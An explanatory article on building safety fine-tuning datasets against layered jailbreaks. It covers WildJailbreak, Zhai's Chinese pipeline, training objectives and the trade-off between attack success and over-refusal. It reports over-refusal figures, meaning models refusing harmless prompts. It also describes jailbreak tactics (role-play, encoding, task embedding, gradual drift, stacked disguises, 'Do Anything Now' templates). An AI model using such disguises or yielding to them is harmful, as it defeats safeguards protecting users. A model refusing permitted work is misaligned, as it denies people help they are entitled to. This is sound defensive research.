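# Building safety training data to defend language models against complex attack instructions

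## What is a complex attack instruction, and what can training data do about it?

Safety training data consists of example prompts and answers that teach a chat model which requests to refuse and which to help with. A model trained only on bluntly worded harmful requests will often refuse those but comply when a user disguises the same request. One remedy is to add disguised requests to the training data, each paired with a safe answer.

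A *plain request* states directly what the user wants. An *attack prompt*, commonly called a jailbreak, is a harmful request that someone has reworded or placed inside other text so that a safety-trained model will answer it. A *complex attack instruction* is an attack prompt that combines several disguises, in one message or over several turns. Zhai (2025) used the phrase in *A Method for Enhancing the Safety of Large Model Generation*, which proposes training models on a wider variety of attacks with more accurate safe answers.

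### Where refusals come from

Developers train chat models in stages, and the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage for one family of models, Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), during which the model learns to predict the next token of text from web crawls, academic papers and other sources. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been systematically trained on when to decline. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developers then show the model prompts with ready-made *target answers* and adjust it to reproduce them. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts the model toward the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores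 them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Olmo 3 learns to refuse harmful requests almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage, using harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and the model after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0%. The rate rose after preference tuning and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second test set, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the final model. The gap between 3.0% and 3.9% means little because the model answered each prompt only once. The rise on AILuminate is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that later training for other goals can weaken refusals.

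The original drop came from a small amount of safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, of which about 110,000, or 5%, come from three safety datasets.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model safety. In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt in a set that included both plain and disguised ones. The team removed every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because in this kind of training a model learns from the contrast between better and worse answers.

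### The kinds of layering

Attackers can disguise a harmful request in several broad ways. They can set it inside a story or ask the model to play a character. Encoding or translating the request keeps it readable to the model but makes it unlike the harmful requests the model learned to refuse. Attackers can also embed a harmful task in a harmless one, for example by asking for a summary of a harmful document. *Cross-Task Defense* (2024) addresses this case with training examples that pair 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens, with ordinary language tasks and refusals. Other attacks hide a single harmful item in a long run of harmless ones, or move a conversation gradually from an innocent topic toward a harmful one so that no single message looks alarming.

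*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disguises into two broader groups, those that change the wording of a request and those that change its context. It treats adaptive attacks separately. In these, an automated search keeps revising a prompt until the model complies.

Real attackers rarely rely on a single tactic. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) finds an average of 6.26 distinct tactics per prompt in 16,854 attack prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations. Prompts in three public safety-training datasets of the time averaged about two. The comparison somewhat overstates the complexity of real attacks, because it includes only logged prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. Still, a model trained on those public datasets had seen much simpler attacks than users were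 already sending.

Layering also seems to make attacks more effective. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining disguises raised the share of successful attacks on one open model from 14.3% to 71.4%. The test was small, however, and the increase was from one to five of seven categories of harm.

### Two explanations from 2023

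The best-known explanation of why disguises work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which dates from the period of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The paper proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

Some attacks exploit *competing objectives*. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Refusing would then mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or breaking the natural flow of the text, so the model may comply with the harmful request.

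*Mismatched generalization* happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned a rare language or an unusual format in pretraining without ever seeing a refusal in that form. If so, it understands a request written that way and answers it.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 attack methods on 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 with none. Combining several simple disguises raised those rates to 94% and 81%, far above what the individual disguises achieved alone. Both models have long been superseded, so these figures don't describe current models.

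There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the model resisted every role-play attack in the test. This targeted training did not protect it against other disguises, and it also led the model to refuse a harmless control request written in the same role-play format.

The two explanations are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but adds that the specific reasons for the failures remain insufficiently understood. More varied training examples can narrow a gap in coverage, but competing objectives are harder to fix. Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective and argued that more data and larger models would not remove it. Training on examples that pair a strong pull to comply with a refusal as the target answer can probably still make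 the model more likely to refuse. The role-play result suggests this, since those attacks relied on the same conflict.

### Defences outside the model

Training is only one way to defend a model. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) separates training-time defences from those that act while the system is in use, such as added safety instructions or filters that check the text going in and coming out. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies, most of which relied on prompt design or fine-tuning. Filters also need training data. The one in *WildGuard* (2024) was trained on 86,759 items that include harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and disguised. A developer can replace a filter without changing the chat model, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, whereas trained refusals come with the weights.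 Wei and colleagues warned that a filter less capable than the model behind it may fail to understand a disguised request that the model understands easily.

### The training objective

Safety fine-tuning has to teach two things at once, refusal of harmful prompts and help with harmless ones, and the usual objective is a weighted sum of the two. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, state it in its basic form. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had earlier used a version with an extra ingredient in the refusal term. Written with averages, it is:

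$$L(\theta) = \alpha \cdot \underset{(x,\,r)\,\in\,D_h}{\text{average}}\ \ell(x, r; \theta) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \cdot \underset{(x',\,a)\,\in\,D_b}{\text{average}}\ \ell(x', a; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts to make L as small as possible. D_h is the set of harmful prompts x, each with a refusal r as its target answer. D_b is the set of harmless prompts x′, each with a helpful answer a as its target. The loss ℓ measures how improbable the target answer is under the model. It is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, summed over the answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

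The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The model gets no safety training at α = 0 and trains only on refusals at α = 1, where nothing in the objective penalises it for refusing everything. Qi and colleagues chose 0.2, with only 256 harmful examples. For the harmless examples, they used the original model's own answers to preserve its behaviour on ordinary requests.

Xue and colleagues use sums instead of the averages in the formula above, so the sizes of the two datasets also affect the balance between the terms. With 250 harmful examples, 22,000 harmless ones and α = 0.2, the refusal term has a weight of 50 and the harmless term has a weight of 17,600, which leaves refusal with well under 1% of the total. Yang and colleagues instead multiply the harmless term by a factor λ, which they set to 1, equivalent to α = 0.5. If a developer mixes all the data together without setting weights,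 the effective α is the share of harmful prompts in the mixture. For Olmo 3, that share is below 5%, because the safety datasets also contain harmless prompts.

### Two error rates

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully, and the *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Lower is better for both. Suppose testers send a model 200 attack prompts and it answers 30 of them harmfully, for an attack success rate of 15%. They also send 250 harmless prompts and it refuses 20, for an over-refusal rate of 8%. If further safety training cuts the harmful answers to 4 but raises the refusals of harmless prompts to 100, the attack success rate falls to 2% and the over-refusal rate rises to 40%. Either rate alone can mislead, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

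Both rates also depend on how testers classify answers. Lin and colleagues note that studies differ mainly in what they accept as a successful attack. Some search the answer for stock refusal phrases, as Xue and colleagues do for both rates. Others use a *judge model*, a language model or classifier that labels prompts or grades answers. Matching phrases takes little compute, but it records a refusal when an answer opens with an apology and then complies. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports finding such answers in Tulu2Mix, a general-purpose fine-tuning dataset.

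### The four-way grid

To keep both error rates low, a dataset needs *harmless lookalikes* as well as attack prompts and ordinary chat. These are harmless prompts that resemble a harmful request or an attack prompt in wording or form, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A prompt can be harmful or harmless, and plain or adversarial (written in the form of an attack), which gives four kinds. WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains all four.

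| | Plain | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A harmful request stated directly. Target answer: a refusal. | A harmful request in disguise. Target answer: a refusal. |
| **Harmless** | A harmless request that shares words or a topic with harmful ones. Target answer: help. | A harmless request in the wrapping of an attack. Target answer: help. |

The harmless row is there to keep the model from learning shortcuts. If every role-play prompt in the data ends in a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing role-play, without learning to identify what the user is asking for. Short requests pose the same problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes adding one-sentence harmless requests to a safety dataset because short task requests would otherwise have appeared almost only with refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) cites studies that trace over-refusal to superficial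 cues in the wording. Over-refusal can also affect ordinary prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that the probability of refusing normal prompts rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety training, when ideally it would have stayed near zero.

The grid doesn't specify which disguises to include, and there are far too many to include them all. *WildTeaming at Scale* groups the tactics from its chat logs into 5,688 clusters. These form about 16 million pairs, and real prompts combine around six tactics. Training data can therefore protect a model against complex attack instructions only if the model generalises from the combinations it has seen to those it has not. Researchers test for this with *held-out attacks*, kinds of attack that they keep out of the training data.

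## How is a safety dataset built, step by step?

Zhai's method is a useful example because it includes most of the usual stages and one researcher carried it out on a small budget. Zhai took a public collection of Chinese safety prompts, added new ones, rewrote the answers, filtered everything with a judge model, and fine-tuned a small model on the result.

### Collecting and labelling the prompts

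The main source was Safety-Prompts, a set of 100,000 Chinese prompts with answers from ChatGPT. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was made. Crowdworkers wrote seed prompts and earned double pay for those that drew an unsafe answer. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5-turbo three seeds at a time and had it write more of the same kind. Seven ordinary topics, such as insults, crime and mental health, account for 70,000 of the prompts. The other 30,000 cover six types of "instruction attack", including role-play and attempts to override an earlier instruction. Most of these are far simpler than a complex attack instruction. Among the handwritten seeds, even role-play, the longest type, averages only about 77 characters.

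To find gaps in the collection, Zhai next used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to label each prompt with its safety theme. Zhai labelled two other datasets, SafetyBench and CValues-Comparison, in the same way, which produced more than 100 labels in total. The three datasets had clearly different mixtures of themes. Some common themes, such as network security, had no category of their own in Safety-Prompts. Other themes, such as extremism and gambling, were rare but important. Without this step, a developer can easily generate thousands of prompts on topics that the data already covers well.

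Zhai calls the step "multi-intent recognition", but the labelling instruction specifies a single tag, and its examples are all topics. A plain request about fraud and a heavily disguised one would get the same label. The labels can therefore show which topics are missing from the dataset but not which kinds of disguise, which is a serious weakness in a method aimed at complex attacks.

### Filling the gaps

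Zhai generated 80,000 more prompts on the themes of most concern. For some, Zhai gave a model a keyword and a few examples; for others, Zhai asked it for questions related to an existing prompt. Safety-trained models often refuse to write such prompts, so Zhai chose models with weaker safety training and raised the randomness of their output. The added randomness also makes the prompts more varied.

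Refusals are an obstacle here. For *S-Eval*, a Chinese and English safety test, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write test prompts about crime, and it refused 80% of the time. An ordinary Qwen chat model never refused, but only 19% of its attempts gave usable prompts after the team removed near-duplicates and prompts that other models answered safely. A Qwen model fine-tuned for the job reached 82.8%. Even a model that never refuses can therefore produce mostly unusable prompts, and many of Zhai's 80,000 new prompts may be mild or repetitive. Zhai's later filters don't check for near-duplicates.

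### Rewriting the answers

The new prompts needed target answers, and Zhai also wanted to replace ChatGPT's unsafe answers. Sun and colleagues report that around 1.6% of ChatGPT's answers were unsafe, which would be about 1,600 in the full set. That figure matches ChatGPT's failure rate on their handwritten test prompts, so it is probably an estimate rather than a count.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the new answers, under instructions to analyse the request from a safety perspective and explain its thinking before responding. Zhai would have preferred a larger model but could not afford one. Prompts from the original set now had two candidate answers, ChatGPT's and Qwen's.

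### Filtering with a judge model

Zhai gave every example three scores. The first is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4. Machine-written prompts are sometimes garbled, so Zhai removed the ones with high perplexity.

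The other two scores came from a judge model, Qwen-turbo, a commercial model in the same family as the model that wrote the answers. It rated the candidate answers from 0 to 1 on safety, accuracy, completeness and agreement with human values, and Zhai selected those with high scores. Qwen-turbo also rated the safety of the prompts, and Zhai selected those with low scores so that the prompts in each risk category would actually be risky.

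Both prompt filters probably have side effects. The fluency filter may remove attacks that exploit mismatched generalization, because encoded text, rare languages and odd formats also tend to have high perplexity. Selecting prompts that look unsafe will tend to remove harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The losses may have been modest, since the final dataset has about 160,000 safety examples. If each remaining prompt has one answer, the filters removed only about 20,000 of the 180,000 prompts.

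Other developers filter much more strictly. For *STAR-1* (2025), a dataset for models that reason before answering, GPT-4o scored both the reasoning and the answers. The team then cut the set to 1,000 examples while keeping it balanced across eight safety categories and 18 data sources.

Filtering clearly reduces the amount of training data needed, but the evidence that it makes models safer is weaker. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports on two reasoning models trained on either 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak or the 5,616 that a judge model selected. Before this training, attacks in the JailbreakBench test succeeded more than 31% of the time against both models. The success rates fell to 2.5% and 1.0% with all the data, and to 4.0% and 1.5% with the selection. Filtering removed 86% of the data and left the models slightly less safe. This is useful when computing power is limited,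 but the result gives no reason to expect filtering to make a model safer.

A judge can also give less safe data a higher score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned models on harmless datasets, then repeated the training with the same answers reformatted as clear lists. For Llama-3 trained on a science and mathematics dataset, reformatting cut the attack success rate from 57.3% to 32.2%. But reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would, often scored the reformatted answers lower than the originals, so a developer choosing by score would often have kept the less safe version.

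*PolicyAlign* (2026) proposes a different criterion, based on the model to be trained. It compares the model's own answer with one written under the safety policy, and keeps the prompts for which the model most strongly prefers its own. This removes prompts that the model already handles safely, which would add little to training. Zhai's filter does not use the model being trained, and Safety-Prompts contains many easy prompts. When Yuan and colleagues tested eleven models in Chinese on 1,000 of its ordinary prompts, nine gave safe answers at least 89% of the time.

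### Mixing and training

Finally, Zhai added 40,000 general instruction examples so the model would keep its other abilities, bringing the total to about 200,000. Safety examples make up 80% of the mixture, compared with about 5% for Olmo 3, although Olmo 3's fine-tuning data also had to cover the model's other skills. The general examples were ordinary tasks, so they give the model little practice in distinguishing attacks from harmless requests that resemble them.

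Zhai trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was very low at 6 × 10⁻⁷. Training levelled off after three passes through the data.

### The reported results

Zhai tested the model before and after training. The scores in the table are percentages of correct answers.

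| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench (safety questions in Chinese) | 56 | about 60 |
| CValues (questions on responsible answers) | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge in Chinese) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The large gains came on Zhai's new 14-category test, in which the model writes its own answers. The safety score rose by more than 30 points on average, and by 59 points on instruction attacks, 53 on insults and 51 on malicious inducement. Each category has only about 100 prompts, but chance variation in the choice of prompts would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 points, so the model's behaviour on these prompts clearly changed.

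The model kept its general ability, as Zhai intended. The very low learning rate may have helped as much as the 40,000 general examples, but we can't tell without a run that omits those examples. The gain on C-Eval is also hard to interpret, because the score on CMMLU, another test of knowledge in Chinese, did not change.

### What the multiple-choice tests can show

SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) state that it contains no adversarial prompts. Random guessing scores 36.7%, and GPT-4 scored 89.2% in Chinese in 2023. A rise from 56 to 60 is therefore a small improvement in recognising safe choices and is not direct evidence about attacks.

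Some evidence suggests that models that recognise unsafe answers also tend to behave safely. When Zhang and colleagues turned 70 of their questions into ordinary open-ended requests, six models' multiple-choice accuracy correlated at 0.91 with their share of safe answers. Six models is a small sample, and there are clear exceptions. In *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the Chinese model Ziya-LLaMA-13B beat ChatGLM-6B on multiple-choice safety questions, 89.3% to 84.4%, but scored only 77.8% to ChatGLM's 95.0% when human graders read the models' own answers to adversarial prompts. Ziya could identify the unsafe answer but still tended to help with harmful requests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats SafetyBench as a complement to attack tests, not a substitute.

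Zhai also reports that the trained model overtook Llama2-Chinese-chat-7B, a much larger model, on SafetyBench, with an average of about 60 against 59.2. The category comparison seems to contain an error, because the larger model's scores closely match a row in the SafetyBench paper but appear under different category headings. That row comes from a test where the larger model saw five worked examples before each question. Without the examples, it scored 52.9%.

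The CValues result is even weaker. The model's score rose from 57.6% to 59.9% on about 1,700 two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%.

### What the 14-category test can show

The new test measures more directly whether the model resists attacks, because a judge grades what the model writes. But the test prompts are not independent of the training data. Zhai sampled them from CValues-Comparison and S-Eval. Xu and colleagues made CValues-Comparison by having ChatGPT expand a pool of seed prompts that included Safety-Prompts, Zhai's main training source. The S-Eval sample came from a pool of 10,000, which matches the number of plain prompts in S-Eval, so most of the attack prompts probably came from CValues-Comparison. The 59-point gain may therefore largely reflect kinds of attacks that were in the training data, and it is weak evidence of how the model handles held-out attacks.

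The categories have the same limitation as the labels. Twelve of the 14 are topics, and only instruction attacks and malicious inducement describe how a user makes a request. The results don't separate prompts with one disguise from prompts with several.

Another problem is that Qwen-turbo both helped choose the training answers and graded the trained model's answers, with a person stepping in only where it was uncertain. If Qwen-turbo confidently labels a certain style of unsafe answer as safe, the filter will favour that style, the model will learn it, and the test will score it as safe.

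Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained small models on answers written by large ones and compared how different judges rated the results. Their bias score is how far a judge's win rate for the model trained on related answers exceeds the average of two judges' ratings. In one comparison, the score was 23.6% when the judge had also written the training answers, 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the writer, and 2.8% when it came from a different series by the same developer. The smallest trained models, including a one-billion-parameter Llama, showed the most bias. These experiments measured general helpfulness, where taste matters more than in judging whether an answer is safe. Such a bias could inflate Zhai's gains but is unlikely to explain all of a 59-point increase.

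Over-refusal is a more serious gap because Zhai did not measure it at all. All the prompts in the 14-category test are meant to be risky, and the general benchmarks don't test for over-refusal either, since their exam questions look nothing like attacks. The dataset gives reason for concern because it has four safety examples for every general one, and its filter probably removes harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

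### Testing the pipeline itself

Even if the safety gains are real, the experiment cannot show that the pipeline produced them. Zhai compared the trained model only with the untrained one, not with a model trained on the unmodified Safety-Prompts data. Zhai also ran no *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. Sun and colleagues had predicted that training on their Safety-Prompts data would bring a significant improvement by itself. That is plausible here because Llama-3.2-1B had probably seen much less safety training in Chinese than in English, so almost any large set of Chinese safety examples might have helped.

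A sound test would start with a model trained on the original prompts, ChatGPT's answers and the same 40,000 general examples. Further models would add the new prompts, the rewritten answers and the filters one at a time, each with the same number of training steps. To judge the filters fairly, one model should also train on a random selection the same size as the filtered set. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance.

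All of these models should then be tested on attacks from a source unrelated to Safety-Prompts, including some that combine several disguises, and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in both plain and adversarial form. The judge should come from outside the Qwen family, and people who don't know which model wrote an answer should check a sample of its verdicts, including confident ones. The test should also include at least one larger model, because a one-billion-parameter model may fail to understand an encoded or heavily layered request and so look safe for a reason that disappears as models improve.

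## Which kinds of training example do the work?

Zhai's experiment used a single training mixture, so it can't show which kinds of example mattered. The clearest open evidence comes from *WildTeaming at Scale*. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities trained the same base model on different combinations of plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) announced the dataset in June 2024. The study's models are all old now, but researchers still train and test with the data, and a 2026 experiment on newer models reproduced one of the main findings.

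### Turning chat logs into attack prompts

WildTeaming, the study's method for producing attack prompts, copies tactics from real users. The team read about 200 of the 16,854 attack prompts from its chat logs and defined 35 tactics by hand. For each of the 16,854 prompts, GPT-4 then extracted the underlying plain request, listed the tactics it recognised and defined any new ones. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics, many of them the same idea under different names. Grouping instances with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters.

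To make a new attack prompt, the team had a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics. For the training data, each selection contained two to seven tactics from the 500 most common clusters, which made the attack instructions complex. The team split the rewriting between GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8x7B to make the prompts more varied.

A rewritten prompt can lose its harmful content or drift from the original request. Training a model to refuse such a prompt could teach it to refuse something harmless. The team therefore used two classifiers to remove low-risk and off-topic candidates. In an attack test on the open model Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming eventually succeeded on 95.1% of requests with or without these filters, but the filters reduced the average number of attempts from 3.64 to 2.46, evidently by removing many candidates that would have failed.

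WildTeaming's main advantage over earlier automated attacks was variety. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack, was about as good at finding one successful attack on Vicuna-7B (94.3% against WildTeaming's 93.1%). But in a test of how often each method could find between one and five clearly different attacks in 30 attempts, WildTeaming averaged 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. Variety matters more for training data than the success rate of the single best attack, because a model trained on the same disguise thousands of times learns little about others.

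### The four types of example

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with target answers. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests across 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 wrote refusals that warn the user and suggest safer alternatives.

The 82,728 harmful prompts in attack form are paired with the refusals given to their plain versions. If GPT-3.5 had answered the attack prompts directly, many of the target answers could have been harmful. In the team's own test, between 44% and 61% of attack prompts succeeded against it, depending on the GPT-3.5 version.

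GPT-4 also wrote 50,050 plain harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones or touch on sensitive topics. Many follow the categories of XSTest, a test of over-refusal with questions such as how to "exterminate" household pests. The team then rewrote harmless prompts in attack form, using the same process as for the harmful ones, which produced 78,706 prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote helpful answers to both sets.

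The training data includes harmless prompts in attack form so that the disguise alone doesn't predict a refusal. Counts of common phrases suggest that this mostly worked. "You are a" appears 15,371 times in the harmful attack prompts and 17,159 times in their harmless counterparts, so it is almost useless as a sign of harm. Some clues remain, such as "I want you", which appears 9,141 times in the harmful set and 3,424 times in the harmless one. The plain prompts are less well matched. "How can I" appears 7,466 times in the harmless set and at most 415 times in the harmful set, so a model could learn part of the difference between harmful and harmless plain prompts from phrasing alone.

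The labels are probably least reliable for prompts in attack form. On a validation set labelled by people, the team's classifier correctly labelled 90% of plain prompts and 81% of those in attack form. If it labelled a harmful prompt harmless, GPT-3.5 might well have answered it, which would have put a harmful target answer into the data.

Other ways of making harmless lookalikes have similar problems. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes replacing the harmful terms in a request with harmless ones, which keeps the wording very close to the original. When safety experts checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because a softened or fictional version of the request still seemed harmful to them.

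### Removing types of example

For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. They had removed answers containing stock refusal phrases from the general data, so the model learned to refuse mainly from WildJailbreak. They then repeated the training without some of the types.

The table shows results as percentages, and lower is better in every column. The plain harmful requests come from HarmBench, a public test set, and the plain harmless ones from XSTest. The prompts in attack form come from WildJailbreak's own test, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

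| Safety examples added | Plain harmful requests answered | Attack prompts answered | Plain harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts in attack form refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Attack form only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
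| Attack-form harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Training on plain examples made the model very good at refusing plain requests but left it vulnerable to disguised ones. The number of safety examples doesn't explain this, although the mixtures with fewer types probably had fewer safety examples. In a separate series with 60,000 safety examples in each mixture, the attack success rate was 2.3% with all four types, 2.8% with attack-form prompts alone and 57.0% with plain prompts alone.

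Learning carried over better in the other direction, from attack examples to plain requests. Training on examples in attack form cut harmful answers to plain requests from 59.1% to 20.8%, although the model had seen no plain safety examples. One possible reason is that a disguised prompt usually still contains the harmful request, so the model gets some practice at recognising it. But 20.8% is still far worse than the 3.1% the model reached with all four types of example, so plain harmful requests still belong in the data.

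The paper concludes that all four types are necessary. The evidence is weakest for the plain harmless prompts. Adding them to the plain harmful ones lowered refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%, a difference of ten prompts out of 250. The model trained with no safety data refused 8.4%.

The case for harmless prompts in attack form is much stronger. However, the team never trained on the other three types together, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain harmless lookalikes could have prevented the refusals in the last column. Ordinary harmless prompts were not enough to prevent them, since every mixture contained 300,000 general examples.

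Safety training did little damage to the model's other abilities. With all four types added, its general-knowledge score on MMLU rose from 49.5 to 49.7, and its mathematics score on GSM8K fell from 35.0 to 33.0. *Tulu 3* (2024) similarly reports that removing the safety data when training a later family of open models left most other skills roughly unchanged.

Safety training can reduce a model's general abilities more when a developer adds it to a finished chat model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on safety and general examples cut its GSM8K score from 84.0 to 67.9. The researchers suspect that the quality of their general examples partly caused the drop.

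### A failure that plain tests can miss

The model trained only on harmful examples had the lowest attack success rate in the table, 0.2%. It also refused 136 of the 250 harmless prompts in attack form, while the model trained on all four types refused 4.

The difference was barely visible on XSTest, where the harmful-only model refused 25 of the 250 harmless prompts and the model trained on all four types refused 22. The model trained only on harmful prompts in attack form refused 18, fewer than the 21 refused by the model with no safety data. A developer who measured over-refusal with XSTest alone would have concluded that this training had not increased it.

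A combined score can hide the problem too. The paper's accuracy figure for WildJailbreak's test averages the share of attack prompts that the model handles safely and the share of harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. The harmful-only model scored 72.7% and the plain-only model 70.7%, even though the first refused far too much and the second answered most of the attacks.

Some recent models show the same gap between plain and attack-form prompts. In tests for *How I Aligned Your Model*, Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of plain harmless prompts and 31.1% of harmless prompts inside attack wrappers. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 3.2% and 13.2%. The disputed harmless labels make the exact rates uncertain, but both tests used the same kind of harmless prompt, so labelling errors probably don't explain the whole gap. However, two of the three Apertus models in the study refused fewer harmless prompts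 inside attack wrappers than in plain form.

### Harmless examples and unfamiliar attacks

Harmless examples seem to have made the Llama 2 model safer as well as more helpful. The team also tested it on 300 prompts that combined HarmBench requests with human-written "Do Anything Now" attack templates. Without safety data, 66.0% of these attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 36.7% with harmful examples only and to 14.0% with all four types of example. When all the training prompts were in attack form, the success rate was 44.3% if they were all harmful and 16.0% if some were harmless.

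This is surprising, because we might expect a model that refuses more than half of harmless prompts written like attacks to refuse almost any real attack. The models trained without harmless examples may have learned to recognise the style of WildTeaming's prompts, which would help less against the "Do Anything Now" templates because their style is different. Training on harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks would have forced the model to rely more on the request itself.

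The benefit is probably real, but it may be smaller than it appears in the main comparison. The paper gives one figure for each mixture, and results on this test vary considerably between similar runs. One model trained on 120,000 examples of all four types had an attack success rate of 25.0%, compared with 14.0% in the main experiment, though 25.0% is still below both harmful-only results.

The target answers may also matter. The team trained another model on three public sources, including two sets of paired answers made for preference tuning. It answered 66.0% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, slightly more than the model trained without safety data. The researchers suggest that the preferred answer in such a pair, though better than the alternative, may still be a poor one to imitate.

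### How many examples are enough?

To study the effect of the quantity of safety data, the team halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added between 2,000 and 60,000 examples from WildJailbreak, divided evenly among the four types.

| Safety examples | WildJailbreak attack prompts answered (%) | "Do Anything Now" attacks answered (%) | Harmless prompts in attack form refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
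| 0 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 9.5 | 33.7 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 3.6 |
| 40,000 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 2.3 | 14.3 | 3.2 |

The first 2,000 examples brought most of the improvement. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless attack-form prompts from 0.4% to 8.8%, but this rate fell again as the dataset grew. With only 500 examples of each type, the model seems to have learned that attack-form prompts are suspicious before it learned to tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

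According to the paper, the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to exceed 95% satisfactory behaviour. This measure averages safe handling of harmful prompts and willingness to answer harmless ones. On WildJailbreak's own attack-form test, the model had already reached 95.2% with 10,000 examples. Larger sets helped more against "Do Anything Now" attacks, whose success rate halved between 10,000 and 40,000 examples, so a developer who looked only at WildJailbreak's test might stop collecting data too early.

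### The same test on newer models

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used WildJailbreak to train two chat models that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 5,000 harmful attack prompts from WildJailbreak, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the prompts that had drawn both safe and harmful answers, and used one of the model's own safe answers as the target.

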